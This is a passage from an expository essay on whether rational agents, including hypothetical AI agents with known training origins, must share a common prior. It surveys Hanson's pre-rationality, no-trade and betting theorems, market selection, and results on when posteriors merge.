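| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In every row, the AIs have removed the influence of the coin. They agree only if their pre-priors give the event the same probability, which Hanson does not require. Any remaining disagreement is consistent with his theorem because, after the repair, each AI's prior would have been the same whichever way the coin landed, so neither could have received the other's. The AIs could then investigate where their pre-priors came from and perhaps find another coin, but repeating the process will lead them to agree only if they eventually reach a stage at which they already agree.

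Dai suggested another solution, in which the AI considers the version of itself that would have existed if the coin had landed the other way. Their positions are symmetric, so if one decides to move to 0.5, it can infer that the other would do the same. If the event happens, an AI at 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16 and an AI at 0.4 has a squared error of 0.36. If it does not happen, the figures are reversed. The average is 0.26 either way, whereas two AIs at 0.5 would each have an error of 0.25. Both versions can therefore agree that moving to 0.5 would reduce their average error, whatever they believe about the event.

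In the discussion of Demski's essay, a commenter imagined a similar case in which people set their prior for every claim by rolling a die and dividing the result by ten. The average prior is then 0.35, and the commenter saw no reason why adopting an average of worthless numbers should make anyone more accurate. Another replied that adopting the average removes the random variation without adding bias. The reply is correct for squared error, since adopting the average reduces the expected error by about 0.03 whether the claims are true or false.

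But these are averages over every prior the agent might have received. An AI that already has the 0.6 prior expects an error of 0.24 if it stays there and 0.25 if it moves. It has a reason to move only if it also cares how accurate it would have been had the coin landed the other way, or if it can make an agreement with a real AI whose prior is 0.4 and whose accuracy it also values. Requiring it to judge its prior as if the coin had not yet been tossed assumes much of what Hanson's argument was supposed to establish.

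### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

Philosophers have discussed the same problem without using priors. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes the causes of a belief from the grounds for it. In his example, he believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it, but many other causes are not reasons. Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* defines irrelevant factors as those that do not bear on the truth of what a person believes. A person might be liberal because they grew up in a liberal household, or an atheist in reaction to very religious parents, but neither upbringing is evidence about politics or God.

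Some philosophers deny that learning of such a cause is ever a reason to give up a belief. They regard the worry as another form of general scepticism, since anyone who demands a justification for every influence on their thinking will eventually run out of them. Others think it sometimes is a reason. A person who suspects their upbringing made them too confident about a tax policy can set that opinion aside and look at the evidence again, relying on beliefs that their upbringing did not affect in the same way.

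A prior is harder to set aside, because an agent needs one to assess any evidence. The difficulty depends on how much of the prior is in doubt. Dai's AI can set aside its probability for one toss and still use what it knows about other coins. The AI in *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* has more of its prior in doubt, because a drunk programmer set its level of optimism by hitting number keys at random. At −100 it would expect disaster everywhere, and at +100 it would expect heaven. The setting affects its view of everything it does not know, so it has no unaffected opinions to use in choosing a better setting. Zero looks neutral only because of how the programmer numbered the scale.

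Another answer, from permissivism, is that the coin flip only determined which of two rational priors Dai's AI would have. This is a good reply to someone who fears that their upbringing led them into error. It does not fully answer Hanson, who claims that an agent cannot consistently keep one of these priors, satisfy his condition and believe that an irrelevant coin flip determined it. He does not claim that either prior is irrational by itself.

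A permissivist therefore has to reject the condition. The best reason to reject it is that it treats the fact that an agent has a certain prior as evidence about the world. The condition requires Ana's pre-agent to become more confident that the universe is open when it learns that Ana has the 0.7 prior. A permissivist can say that Ana's prior is how she interprets evidence and is not itself evidence. Ana can then admit that she might have interpreted the evidence differently without having to think that the universe would probably have been different too.

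### Agents with open training records

Agents that could read full records of their own training would not have to guess where their priors came from, although how much such records would reveal about real systems is a separate question. They could also regard their priors as products of someone else's decisions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) takes this view of a prior that a designer builds into an AI, treating it as an algorithmic component like any other. On this view, it makes little sense to evaluate the AI relative to that prior, which evaluators should treat as part of what they are evaluating. The paper proposes using the beliefs of the designer or a third party instead. An outsider can do this easily, but an AI evaluating its own prior still needs to get probabilities from somewhere.

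Hanson's argument is most persuasive for two agents that differ only by random seed. A seed is the number from which a computer generates its apparently random choices during training, such as a network's starting values and the order in which it sees examples. Suppose a developer trains two agents on the same data with the same program, and one gives an event a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.4. According to the records, the developer picked the seeds without regard to the event. Neither agent can claim that its seed was more likely to lead to the truth, so neither can satisfy the condition and keep its probability.

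Agents that began as copies of one earlier model and diverged only in later training may also be able to consult that model. Cowen and Hanson consider a similar idea about people. Most people think that a person should keep the same prior throughout life. If the reason is that each later self comes directly from an earlier one, the same reasoning would apply to parents and children, and so to all humans, since they share an ancestor. Few people accept that conclusion, and nobody can consult the ancestor, whereas a developer who kept the earlier model can run it on the same question. But the earlier model will not have learned from the later training data, so the agents would still have to agree on how to account for that data.

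Alternatively, the developer could train a hundred more agents with new seeds and find that they give the event an average probability of 0.53. Both agents could move to this figure, much as Hanson's siblings could move to the average attitude of their species. Doing so would remove the effect of the seeds but not any bias that the data or the program gave all the agents.

Even agents that agree that their difference is an accident would still need to agree on how and when to average their probabilities. Suppose two agents give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, then see evidence that is nine times as likely if the event does not happen. If they average first, they start from 0.7 and move to about 0.21. If they update first, they move to 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3. A commenter on *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* noted that averaging the logarithms of their odds avoids this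 dependence on order. In this example, it gives 0.25 either way.

The comparison with siblings fits agents from different developers less well. Hanson's remarks about inheritance apply within a species, and Demski suggests Hanson might concede that his argument cannot establish a common prior with aliens. Two developers may choose priors by such different methods that swapping the resulting priors would not be symmetrical. Suppose one developer tried many priors on old forecasting questions and kept the most accurate, while the other typed in a number at random. If the second developer's agent read both records, it would have good reason to move towards the other agent's prior. It might do so by ordinary updating, since the test results are evidence about which prior to trust.

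More often, both developers will have had sensible reasons for their choices. One may have given more weight to simple hypotheses, while the other may have worried more about missing complicated ones. Each agent may read both records and conclude that its own developer chose better. The agents then have a real dispute about the origins of their priors, and Hanson's condition allows each to keep its prior if it believes its own developer's method was more likely to lead to the truth.

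Indexical independence suggests a way to check such a belief. Someone could remove the names from both records and ask each agent which method it trusts more, without telling the agent which developer made it. An agent that preferred its own developer's method only when it knew whose method it was would be favouring itself, like John in his comparison with Mary. An agent that still preferred that method with the names removed would pass the check, though its developer may also have given it the standards it used to judge the records.

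## Whether a willingness to bet reveals different priors

Two agents that have different priors and trust them should be willing to bet against each other. If one gives rain a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4, the first will pay more for a ticket that wins if it rains than the second would ask for it. But agents with a common prior also have different probabilities when they have seen different evidence, so a willingness to bet reveals different priors only if something stops those agents from betting.

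### Why private information gives no reason to bet

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, consider a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate on it. They prove that such a report gives traders no reason to trade under these conditions:

- the traders have a common prior (a weaker condition will also do);
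- none of them likes risk for its own sake;
- they start from an efficient allocation, meaning that no trade agreed before the private reports arrived could have benefited one of them without harming another;
- it is common knowledge that the proposed trade is feasible and that everyone accepts it.

Every trader is then indifferent between trading and not trading, and traders who dislike risk do not trade at all.

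To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that everyone accepts a trade, and one trader expects to gain from it. As in the proof of Aumann's theorem, the true state lies in a block that, for each trader, is a union of that trader's cells. No trader expects to lose in any of its own cells in the block. Now suppose that, before anyone had a report, the traders had considered a plan to make this trade if the state was in the block and otherwise do nothing. Each trader could have valued the plan by averaging its expected gain over its own cells. None would have expected to lose and one would have expected to gain, so the starting allocation was not efficient after all.

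In an example from the same paper, two agents with a common prior bet a dollar on a quantity that is either 1 or 2. Agent 1 wins if it is 1, and agent 2 wins if it is 2. One of five signals has occurred.

| Signal | Probability that it occurs and the quantity is 1 | Probability that it occurs and the quantity is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
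| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Agent 1 learns which of {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains the signal. Agent 2 learns which of {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} contains it. If the signal is 3, each agent thinks it has a 2/3 chance of winning. Agent 1 also knows that agent 2 likes the bet, because agent 2 would think its own chance of winning was 2/3 if the signal were 3 and 5/9 if it were 4. Agent 2 likewise knows that agent 1 likes the bet. Agents who reason no further than this will bet.

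If the agents do reason further, they won't bet. Agent 2 would refuse on signal 1, where its chance of winning is only 1/5. So if agent 1 observed {1, 2} and agent 2 accepted, the signal would have to be 2, where agent 1's chance is 1/4. Agent 1 should therefore refuse on {1, 2}. It should also refuse on signal 5, so by similar reasoning agent 2 should refuse on {4, 5}. Only signal 3 remains, where the chances are even, and agents with any dislike of risk will refuse an even bet. Milgrom and Stokey mention that the economist Milton Harris called their result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would have him as a member.

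A bet alone is therefore not enough to show that two agents have different priors, since agents with a common prior may bet if they have not thought through what the other's acceptance means. The bet shows different priors only if both agents still accept it when their acceptance is common knowledge.

Traders who refuse to bet may still have different priors. Milgrom and Stokey separate the facts that affect traders' payoffs, such as the size of the harvest, from signals about those facts. Their no-trade result requires traders to agree on how probable each signal is for each size of harvest, but not on how probable each size of harvest is. Traders can disagree about the harvest because the efficient allocation they start from already includes any bets they wanted to make on that disagreement. The proof then replaces each payment in a proposed trade with its average for a given harvest, and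 traders who agree about the signals also agree about these averages.

After traders reach an efficient allocation, a public signal will lead them to trade again only if they disagree about how much more probable the signal is under one harvest than under another. Maria and Jonas, the scientists who gave a simpler law odds of 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, agreed that their data favoured the complex law by a factor of 2.5. Their different odds gave them reason to bet before they saw the data. If they had bet as much as they wanted then, the data would have given them no reason to bet again.

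### Trades that do not need different priors

Some trades look like bets but don't require the parties to hold different beliefs. Suppose a farmer earns 100 if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry, while an ice-cream seller earns 100 if it is dry and nothing if it is wet. Both dislike risk and think a wet summer and a dry one are equally likely. If they agree that whoever does well will pay the other 50, each is sure of having 50. Someone who saw only the payments might conclude that the farmer was betting on a dry summer.

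Two agents with the same prior may bet as a form of insurance, which the no-trade theorem allows when their starting allocation is not efficient. Milgrom and Stokey add that when traders can't insure directly against the outcomes that matter to them, they may bet on related signals as an imperfect substitute. People also trade because one of them needs money sooner, or because they enjoy gambling. Agents that can read each other's utilities and accounts could rule out these explanations, but an outsider watching a market usually can't.

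### A bet between agents with the same evidence

Suppose two agents have the same evidence but assign an event probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, like the pair at the end of the nine-state exchange. The agent who assigns 1/2 pays the other 5 and receives 12 if the event occurs.

| | Gain if the event occurs | Gain if it does not | Expected gain by its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at 1/2 | 7 | −5 | 1 |
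| Agent at 1/3 | −7 | 5 | 1 |

Both agents would accept any price between 4 and 6, and neither would withdraw if all of this were common knowledge. In the five-signal example, an agent's acceptance was a clue to what it had observed. Here each agent already knows what the other has observed and that the other accepts because of its prior.

How much they bet depends on their attitude to risk. Agents that cared only about expected money would stake everything they had. Suppose instead that each has 70 and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that doubling its wealth always adds the same amount of utility. Both then want exactly two of these bets. The agent at 1/2 will have 84 if the event occurs and 60 if it doesn't, and the other will have 56 or 80. After that, the expected gain from any further bet on the event would be too small to justify the risk for at least one of them, so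 they would stop betting against each other even though their priors still differ.

Agents may also decline to bet because they assign a claim a range of probabilities, as one version of uniqueness allows. If one agent's range is 0.3 to 0.5, the other's is 0.4 to 0.6, and each accepts only bets that are favorable across its whole range, no price will suit both. A bet also needs an outcome that someone can check, so Hanson's astronomers could hardly bet on whether the universe is infinite.

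### When a missing common prior guarantees a bet

Agents that still have private evidence may be willing to bet against each other even if they don't openly disagree about the probability of any event. In a model with finitely many states, if their beliefs fit no common prior, there is always a bet from which every agent expects to gain in every state. Because they all expect to gain in every state, it is common knowledge that they do. In *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Morris (2020) traces this converse of the no-trade theorem to his 1991 thesis and, in an implicit form, to earlier work by Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle. Feinberg (2000) published an independent proof in *Characterizing Common Priors in the Form of Posteriors*.

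In Gul's rain example, agent 1 always expects the quantity Y to be 0.11 and agent 2 always expects it to be 0.12. If agent 2 pays agent 1 0.115 in exchange for Y, each expects to gain 0.005 from the bet.

*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet 1998) shows geometrically why there must be a bet. With four states, each probability distribution is a point in a tetrahedron with one corner per state. Agent 1's posteriors, one for when it sees rain and one for when it doesn't, are two such points. The priors that could have led to them are their mixtures, which form the straight line between the points. Agent 2's possible priors form another line. A common prior would lie on both lines, but in Gul's example the lines do not meet, so a flat surface can pass between them. One such surface contains all the distributions under which the expected value of Y is 0.115. The expected value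 is lower on agent 1's side and higher on agent 2's, so both expect to gain if agent 1 sells Y to agent 2 for 0.115.

In larger models, an agent's possible priors form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. If two such sets share no point, a flat surface separates them, and that surface corresponds to a bet. Samet extends the argument to any number of agents, whose gains and losses must sum to zero in every state.

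It is easier to show that a common prior rules out such a bet. If every agent expected to gain in every state, each agent's average gain under the common prior would be positive. But the agents' gains add up to zero in every state, so their average gains must also add up to zero.

Once agents have pooled their evidence, each has only one posterior, so its set of possible priors over the remaining states shrinks to a single point. Because two different points can always be separated, transparent agents whose posteriors differ can always find a bet that each expects to gain from, although they may refuse it for one of the reasons above.

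As with Aumann's theorem, the betting result depends on whether the agents' current beliefs fit a common prior, not on which priors they started with. In Hellman's eight-state example, the agents started with different priors but reached beliefs that fit a uniform prior, so no bet would then appeal to both. Before they received any evidence, however, one gave the last four states a probability of 5/9 and the other gave them 3/4. Only early bets would have revealed this difference, such as a ticket priced at 0.65 that paid 1 in any of those four states, which the first agent would have sold and the second would have bought.

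Agents may also bet despite having a common prior if that prior gives the actual situation zero probability, as in Bonanno and Nehring's misspelling example. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, give a case in which both agents know only which of two cells, {1, 2} or {3, 4}, contains the state. In the first cell, they agree that the two states are equally likely. In the second, agent 1 considers 3 and 4 equally likely, while agent 2 is certain of 3. A prior with all its weight on states 1 and 2 fits both agents' beliefs. Yet if the state is 3, both will accept a bet in which agent 1 pays 1 to agent 2 in state 3 and receives 2 in state 4, because agent 1 expects to gain 1/2 and agent 2 expects to gain 1. To exclude such bets, the common prior must give positive probability to every cell of every agent. In a finite model, such a prior exists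 exactly when there is no bet from which no agent ever expects to lose and at least one sometimes expects to gain.

Samet's *Common Priors and Markov Chains* (1996) describes a test for a common prior that involves no money. Someone asks what agent 1 expects a quantity to be, then what agent 2 expects agent 1's answer to be, then what agent 1 expects that answer to be, and so on. The answers converge to a fixed value. If the agents' cells all join into one block, the agents have a common prior exactly when, for every quantity, this value is the same whichever agent answers first. In Gul's example, the answers for Y stay at 0.11 if agent 1 goes first and at 0.12 if agent 2 does.

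### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, agents may lack a common prior and still have no bet that they would all accept. Feinberg's proof covers infinite models that satisfy a condition called compactness, and he gives an example to show that the condition is necessary.

Suppose there are infinitely many states, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Anne's cells are {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, Ben's are {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on, and each considers the two states in any of their own pairs equally likely. A common prior would have to give every state the same probability, which is impossible with infinitely many states.

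Suppose each of them always expects to gain at least 1 from a bet. Then Anne must receive at least 1 in state 0. Ben pays that 1, so to gain 1 on average over {0, 1} he must receive at least 3 in state 1. Anne pays that 3, so she must receive at least 5 in state 2. The payments grow by at least 2 at every step, so the stakes cannot have a limit. The same is true for any other fixed minimum gain, however small.

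Hellman and Pintér restore the equivalence in *Charges and Bets* by allowing a looser kind of prior, which can give every state a probability of zero and still give the whole set a probability of one. For Anne and Ben, it would be like choosing a whole number completely at random. In *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (2025), they extend the stricter result, about bets from which nobody ever expects to lose, to infinite models. But they find that no single distribution, or even a set of distributions, can always represent the agreement between the agents' beliefs, so they suggest speaking of consistent beliefs instead of a common prior. Infinite models can also make the timing of a bet matter. In an example in Hellman and Levy's *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, agents cannot agree on any trade before they receive their signals, but will always agree on one afterwards.

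### Whether a middleman's profit shows irrationality

A middleman can make a guaranteed profit from two agents who assign an event probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. He pays the first agent 4.5 for a promise of 12 if the event occurs, and sells the same promise to the second for 5.5. The first agent expects to pay out 4 and the second expects to receive 6, so each expects to gain 0.5. If the event occurs, the middleman passes the 12 from the first agent to the second, and he keeps 1 whether or not it occurs. In a finite model, a middleman can guarantee a profit whenever the agents' beliefs fit no common prior, by arranging a bet from which they all expect to gain and charging each a fee smaller than their expected gain.

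Bayesians often defend the laws of probability by showing that an agent who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The middleman's profit seems to support common priors in the same way, since the two agents together lose 1 whatever happens.

But neither agent has accepted bets that are certain to lose it money. The agent at 1/2 gains 6.5 if the event occurs, and the agent at 1/3 gains 4.5 if it doesn't. They have done badly as a group, because together they are certain to lose 1 to the middleman, which they could have kept by betting directly with each other. But finding fault with either individual requires the further premise that the two ought to act as one.

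Different tastes give a middleman the same opportunity. If one person values a concert ticket at 40 and another values it at 60, the middleman can buy it from the first for 45, sell it to the second for 55 and keep 10. Nobody concludes that the two people should like concerts equally. A defender of common priors could reply that the ticket goes to someone who enjoys it more, whereas the bets only leave the pair poorer. The reply has some force when the agents have the same goal. If they manage money for one owner, for example, the owner is certain to lose 1 and has good reason to stop them. But the owner only needs to coordinate their bets. Two agents that cared only about the owner's total and could see both transactions would refuse the combination without either changing its prior. They would still have to agree on which bets to make, as agents that merge must do.

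Hellman and Pintér also find that avoiding money pumps, their term for arrangements of this kind, determines which distributions can count as priors for a single agent's posteriors. It determines less for several agents, for whom they define more than one kind of money pump, each matching a different kind of common prior. They leave the choice among these to the modeller.

Some game theorists have assumed the group standard outright. Morris reports that Nau and McCardle showed that players' choices form a correlated equilibrium if no outside observer can profit by betting with them. Their result replaces Aumann's assumption of a common prior with an assumption about betting. Morris also proves a version in which the outsider has a prior, and can expect no profit exactly when that prior fits all the players' beliefs. But this profit is only an expected one, so if the players had a common prior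 that differed from the outsider's, he and they would both expect to gain from the same bets.

The middleman's argument even gives an agent a reason not to adopt another's prior. Suppose the middleman knows that the agent at 1/2 will move to 1/3 tomorrow without receiving any evidence. He can sell that agent the promise today for 5.5 and buy it back tomorrow for 4.5, so this time a single agent is certain to lose 1. The agent could avoid the loss by foreseeing its change of mind and refusing to buy, or by keeping its prior.

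### Whether agents with less accurate priors lose their wealth

If two agents keep betting, the one with the more accurate probabilities should tend to win. Suppose the two agents with 70 each and logarithmic utilities bet on a long series of separate events, and the first always gives each event a probability of 1/3 while the second gives it 1/2. When an event occurs, the ratio of the second agent's wealth to the first's is multiplied by 3/2, as when 70 and 70 become 56 and 84. When an event doesn't occur, the ratio is multiplied by 3/4. Each multiplier is the ratio of the probabilities the second and first agents gave to what happened. One round of each kind therefore multiplies the wealth ratio by 9/8. If 50 events out of 100 occur, the first agent ends up with less than 0.3% of the money.

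Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) builds on a 1992 result by Lawrence Blume and David Easley. They found that among agents who all save in the same way, those who maximise the expected logarithm of the next period's outcome eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody follows that rule, agents with inaccurate predictions may survive. Sandroni lets agents choose how much to save, and shows that among equally patient agents, those who predict accurately end up the richest and drive the rest out of the market.

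Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, find that in complete markets, where agents can trade promises that depend on any possible outcome, an agent's survival depends only on its beliefs and its patience. Greater patience can make up for less accurate beliefs. Suppose the agent at 1/2 saves 90% of its wealth each round and the agent at 1/3 saves 97%. Over two rounds, the extra saving multiplies the less accurate agent's relative wealth by about 1.16, while its worse bets divide it by only 9/8, or 1.125, so that agent will eventually own almost everything.

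Other things being equal, complete markets favour agents that learn by Bayes' rule and whose priors do not exclude the truth. Among these, they favour agents with fewer unknown quantities to estimate, because these agents learn faster and so lose less while learning. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets these results can fail and attitudes to risk can affect who survives. An agent that is too optimistic about its returns might save more than an accurate agent and outlast it. Blume and Easley also later showed that the conditions for survival in this early work are necessary but not sufficient.

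Even where selection works, it doesn't make the surviving beliefs as accurate as they could be. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that a market that selects the most accurate agent loses the benefit of averaging opposite errors. If an event's true probability is 0.5 and two equally patient agents put it at 0.4 and 0.59, the market will favour the second agent, although the average of their estimates, 0.495, is much closer to the true probability.

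Market selection changes who has the money without changing what anyone believes. It gives neither agent a reason to revise its prior in advance, because each expects to be the survivor. The agent at 1/3 expects events to occur a third of the time and the other agent to lose its wealth. An agent that cared more about keeping its money than about increasing it could refuse to bet and keep both its money and its prior, though by its own probabilities it would be giving up an expected gain.

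## Whether shared evidence makes the starting priors irrelevant

If two agents with different priors see enough of the same data, their posteriors may become so close that the difference hardly matters. They would then agree in practice without a common prior. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe this as a standard reply to the complaint that personal priors deprive science of objectivity. The strength of this reply depends on which possibilities the priors rule out, how much data will arrive and whether the agents agree on what the data mean.

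### Two priors and one coin

Suppose Nora and Omar watch the same tosses of a coin and don't know its bias, the share of tosses that land heads in the long run. Each has a prior from the Beta family, which has two parameters, a and b. After k heads in n tosses, an agent with the prior Beta(a, b) gives heads on the next toss a probability of

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The prior therefore works like a + b imaginary tosses, a of which landed heads. Nora's prior is Beta(1, 1), which spreads her probability evenly over all biases. Omar's is Beta(9, 1), which strongly favours heads. Suppose half of the real tosses land heads.

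| Tosses | Heads | Nora's probability for the next toss | Omar's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The tosses have not made their priors more alike. Omar's odds for a bias of about 0.6 over one of about 0.5 were 4.3 times Nora's before the first toss, and they still are, because Bayes' rule multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor. But after 200 tosses those odds are about 1 to 59 for Nora and 1 to 14 for Omar, so both consider 0.6 unlikely and the difference barely affects their forecasts of the next toss.

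The starting prior affects other forecasts more. After the same 200 tosses, Nora's probability that the coin will land heads more than 51% of the time in the long run is about 0.39, and Omar's is about 0.60. After 2,000 tosses, their probabilities are 0.19 and 0.24. Two agents can thus agree closely on one question and disagree substantially on another, even with the same data.

### When forecasts must converge

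In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about such cases in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*. Its main condition is absolute continuity. Nora's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Omar's if she gives zero probability to every event to which he gives zero. If so, and if both see the same growing body of data, Nora is certain that their posteriors will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities, across all events the data could eventually settle, will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds in the other direction, Omar is certain of this too.

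QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the full proof, which tracks the probability that Omar's prior gave to the data so far, divided by the probability that Nora's gave. This ratio starts at 1, is about 1/25 after 100 heads in 200 tosses, and will settle at 1/28 if half of all later tosses land heads. Absolute continuity ensures that the ratio settles at some positive number. Once it has nearly settled, no future data can favour one agent's forecasts much over the other's, which is possible only if the forecasts are nearly the same.

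"Certain" here means having probability one under the agent's own prior. Nora gives every exact bias a probability of zero, so the theorem does not cover a coin whose bias is exactly 0.5, though a separate result does.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long convergence takes. QuantEcon simulates a coin with a bias (probability of heads) of 0.65 and two agents with the priors Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1), whose initial probabilities of heads are 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 tosses, their forecasts of the next toss differ by about 0.01, but their probabilities for some event still differ by 0.23. In another simulation, QuantEcon draws the biases of 80 coins from the first agent's prior. After 2,000 tosses, the largest difference between the agents' probabilities for the same event still averages 0.30 across the coins. The agents converge most slowly on coins that almost never land heads, because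 the second agent's prior nearly rules them out.

### Priors that exclude different possibilities

An agent that gives a hypothesis a probability of zero will never raise it by Bayes' rule. If one agent is certain that a coin's bias is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75, no number of tosses will change either agent's belief.

Few agents would start out so dogmatic, but priors can also differ in less obvious ways in what they exclude. Suppose Petra's prior is like Nora's, except that she assigns a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair. After 100 heads in 200 tosses, Petra's probability for that hypothesis is 0.56. Nora's is zero and will stay there even if the tosses keep splitting evenly between heads and tails. Yet both assign a probability of 0.50 to heads on the next toss.

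Nielsen and Stewart prove a Consensus-or-Polarization Law that applies to this case. Nine-tenths of Petra's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Nora's, and one-tenth is not. By the law, Petra must give probability 0.9 to their posteriors merging and 0.1 to the largest difference between them growing to one. Nora gives probability zero to everything that Petra does, so she is certain that their posteriors will merge. The agents could read each other's priors, see all this in advance and still have no reason to change their own.

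Even a rational prior has to exclude some possibilities, because there are more possible biases than any prior can give positive probability to. Nora could reserve some probability for a fair coin and some for a bias of 1/3, and she would still leave out almost all the others. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality therefore doesn't require absolute continuity, since nobody has said which prior a rational prior should be absolutely continuous with respect to. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* proposes restrictions on beliefs, which it calls "extra rational" and bases on experiments on how people behave. Such restrictions might describe people well, but breaking them would not show that an agent was irrational.

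These exclusions matter less if the agents only need to predict what they will observe. Nora and Petra will forecast the next thousand tosses nearly identically whether or not the coin is fair, though they will still disagree about why it behaves as it does.

### Questions on which little data will come

Many questions, unlike coin tosses, won't be repeated often enough to make the starting priors irrelevant. The agents at 0.6 and 0.4 have odds of 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, so one agent's odds are 2.25 times the other's whatever evidence they share. If that evidence is 100 times as likely when the event happens as when it doesn't, their probabilities rise to 0.993 and 0.985, and they can ignore the difference. If it is only twice as likely, they rise to 0.75 and 0.57. For Hanson's astronomers, who disagree about whether the universe is infinite, decisive evidence may never arrive. Agents may also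 have to act before such evidence arrives.

A small amount of shared evidence can even make agents disagree more. In an example that Nielsen and Stewart adapt, one agent gives some event G a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. Someone is about to toss a fair coin whose outcome is independent of G. The coin "matches" G if it lands heads and G happens, or if it lands tails and G doesn't happen. Both agents give a match a probability of 1/2. Then they see the coin land heads. A match now requires G, so their probabilities for a match change to 0.1 and 0.9.

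Neither agent has made a mistake. They had disagreed about G all along, but their disagreement did not affect their answers until the coin result made it decisive. More generally, shared evidence moves two agents in opposite directions when one thinks the evidence is more likely if the event happens than if it doesn't, and the other thinks the reverse. An agent's prior includes how likely it considers the evidence under each hypothesis.

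### Data whose meaning is in doubt

Nora and Omar disagree about the coin's bias, but they agree on what a head is evidence for. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that long-run agreement depends heavily on interpreting the evidence the same way.

In their model, two agents want to know whether the state is A or B, and both see the same endless series of signals, each either *a* or *b*. In the standard version, both know how often *a* occurs in each state, say 70% of the time in A and 30% in B. The share of *a* signals in a long series then reveals the state to both, whatever their priors.

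Now each agent has a little doubt. Agent 1 is 99% sure that the share of a is within half a percentage point of 70% in state A and of 30% in state B. Agent 2 is 99% sure that it is within half a percentage point of 72% in A and of 28% in B. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the signals are uninformative, in which case any share is as likely in A as in B. Agent 1's prior for A is 1/3 and agent 2's is 2/3.

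| Share of a in the long run | Agent 1's posterior for A | Agent 2's posterior for A |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1/3 | almost 1 |
| 70% | almost 1 | 2/3 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 30% | almost 0 | 2/3 |
| 28% | 1/3 | almost 0 |

If the share is 70%, agent 1 sees the share it expected in state A and becomes almost certain of A. Agent 2 expected 72% or 28%. With enough signals, it can no longer attribute the difference to chance, so it concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to its prior. Whatever the share is, the probabilities the agents assign to A end up at least about 1/3 apart. Each agent is nearly certain from the start that it will learn the state and that the other won't.

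A few hundred signals are too few to distinguish 70% from 72%, so both agents would at first become almost certain of A, and agent 2 would drift back only after tens of thousands of signals. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that, when the doubt is small, agents can agree closely in the medium run and then disagree permanently. An observer who stopped watching too early would think that the priors no longer mattered.

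This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. Their theorem implies that the agents will come to agree about the share of *a* among future signals, but not that they will agree about the state, which is what they wanted to know. Similarly, economists who agree on what the next ten studies of a policy will find may still disagree about what the policy does, because some of them distrust the method.

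Agents may not even know which way a signal points. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors who look for nuclear residue in a country they suspect of a secret weapons programme. Residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue in every building would suggest that the instruments were faulty.

The numbers above rely on beliefs in which probability drops abruptly at a boundary, and few agents would have such beliefs. The general theorem shows that for every standard model, some arbitrarily small doubt leads to lasting disagreement, but it does not show that every small doubt does. In one family of cases in the paper, the outcome depends on how quickly an agent's probability falls as the share moves away from the expected one. Agreement survives if the probability falls as fast as a normal curve, but can fail if it falls more slowly, as with the Pareto distributions that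 economists often use for incomes.

To converge, these agents would need a different kind of evidence, such as a test of the signals in a case where they already knew the state, and they would have to agree on what that test meant. More signals of the same kind would not help, nor would inspecting each other, because the model already assumes that they know each other's priors and doubts.

### Universal priors

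Agents could avoid excluding each other's hypotheses by adopting priors that give some weight to every hypothesis a computer can express. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in the 1960s. In his prior, a hypothesis's weight halves with every extra bit in its shortest program, so a hypothesis that takes 10 bits gets 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.

The length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it, so priors based on program length can differ, but only by a limited amount. If one machine can imitate another using a 20-bit interpreter, then any program for the second also runs on the first with at most 20 extra bits. The first machine's prior therefore gives every hypothesis at least about a millionth of the weight that the second's does. An interpreter also exists in the other direction, so neither prior gives zero weight to a hypothesis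 that has positive weight under the other.

Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent makes a limited number of mistakes when it uses a universal prior to predict a sequence of zeros and ones generated by some program. Changing the machine changes the limit only by a constant, but the constant can be large. Twenty bits of interpreter correspond to the evidence from twenty observations that are certain under one hypothesis and coin tosses under its rival. A real interpreter might take thousands of bits, so the choice of machine could decide the answer to a question with little data.

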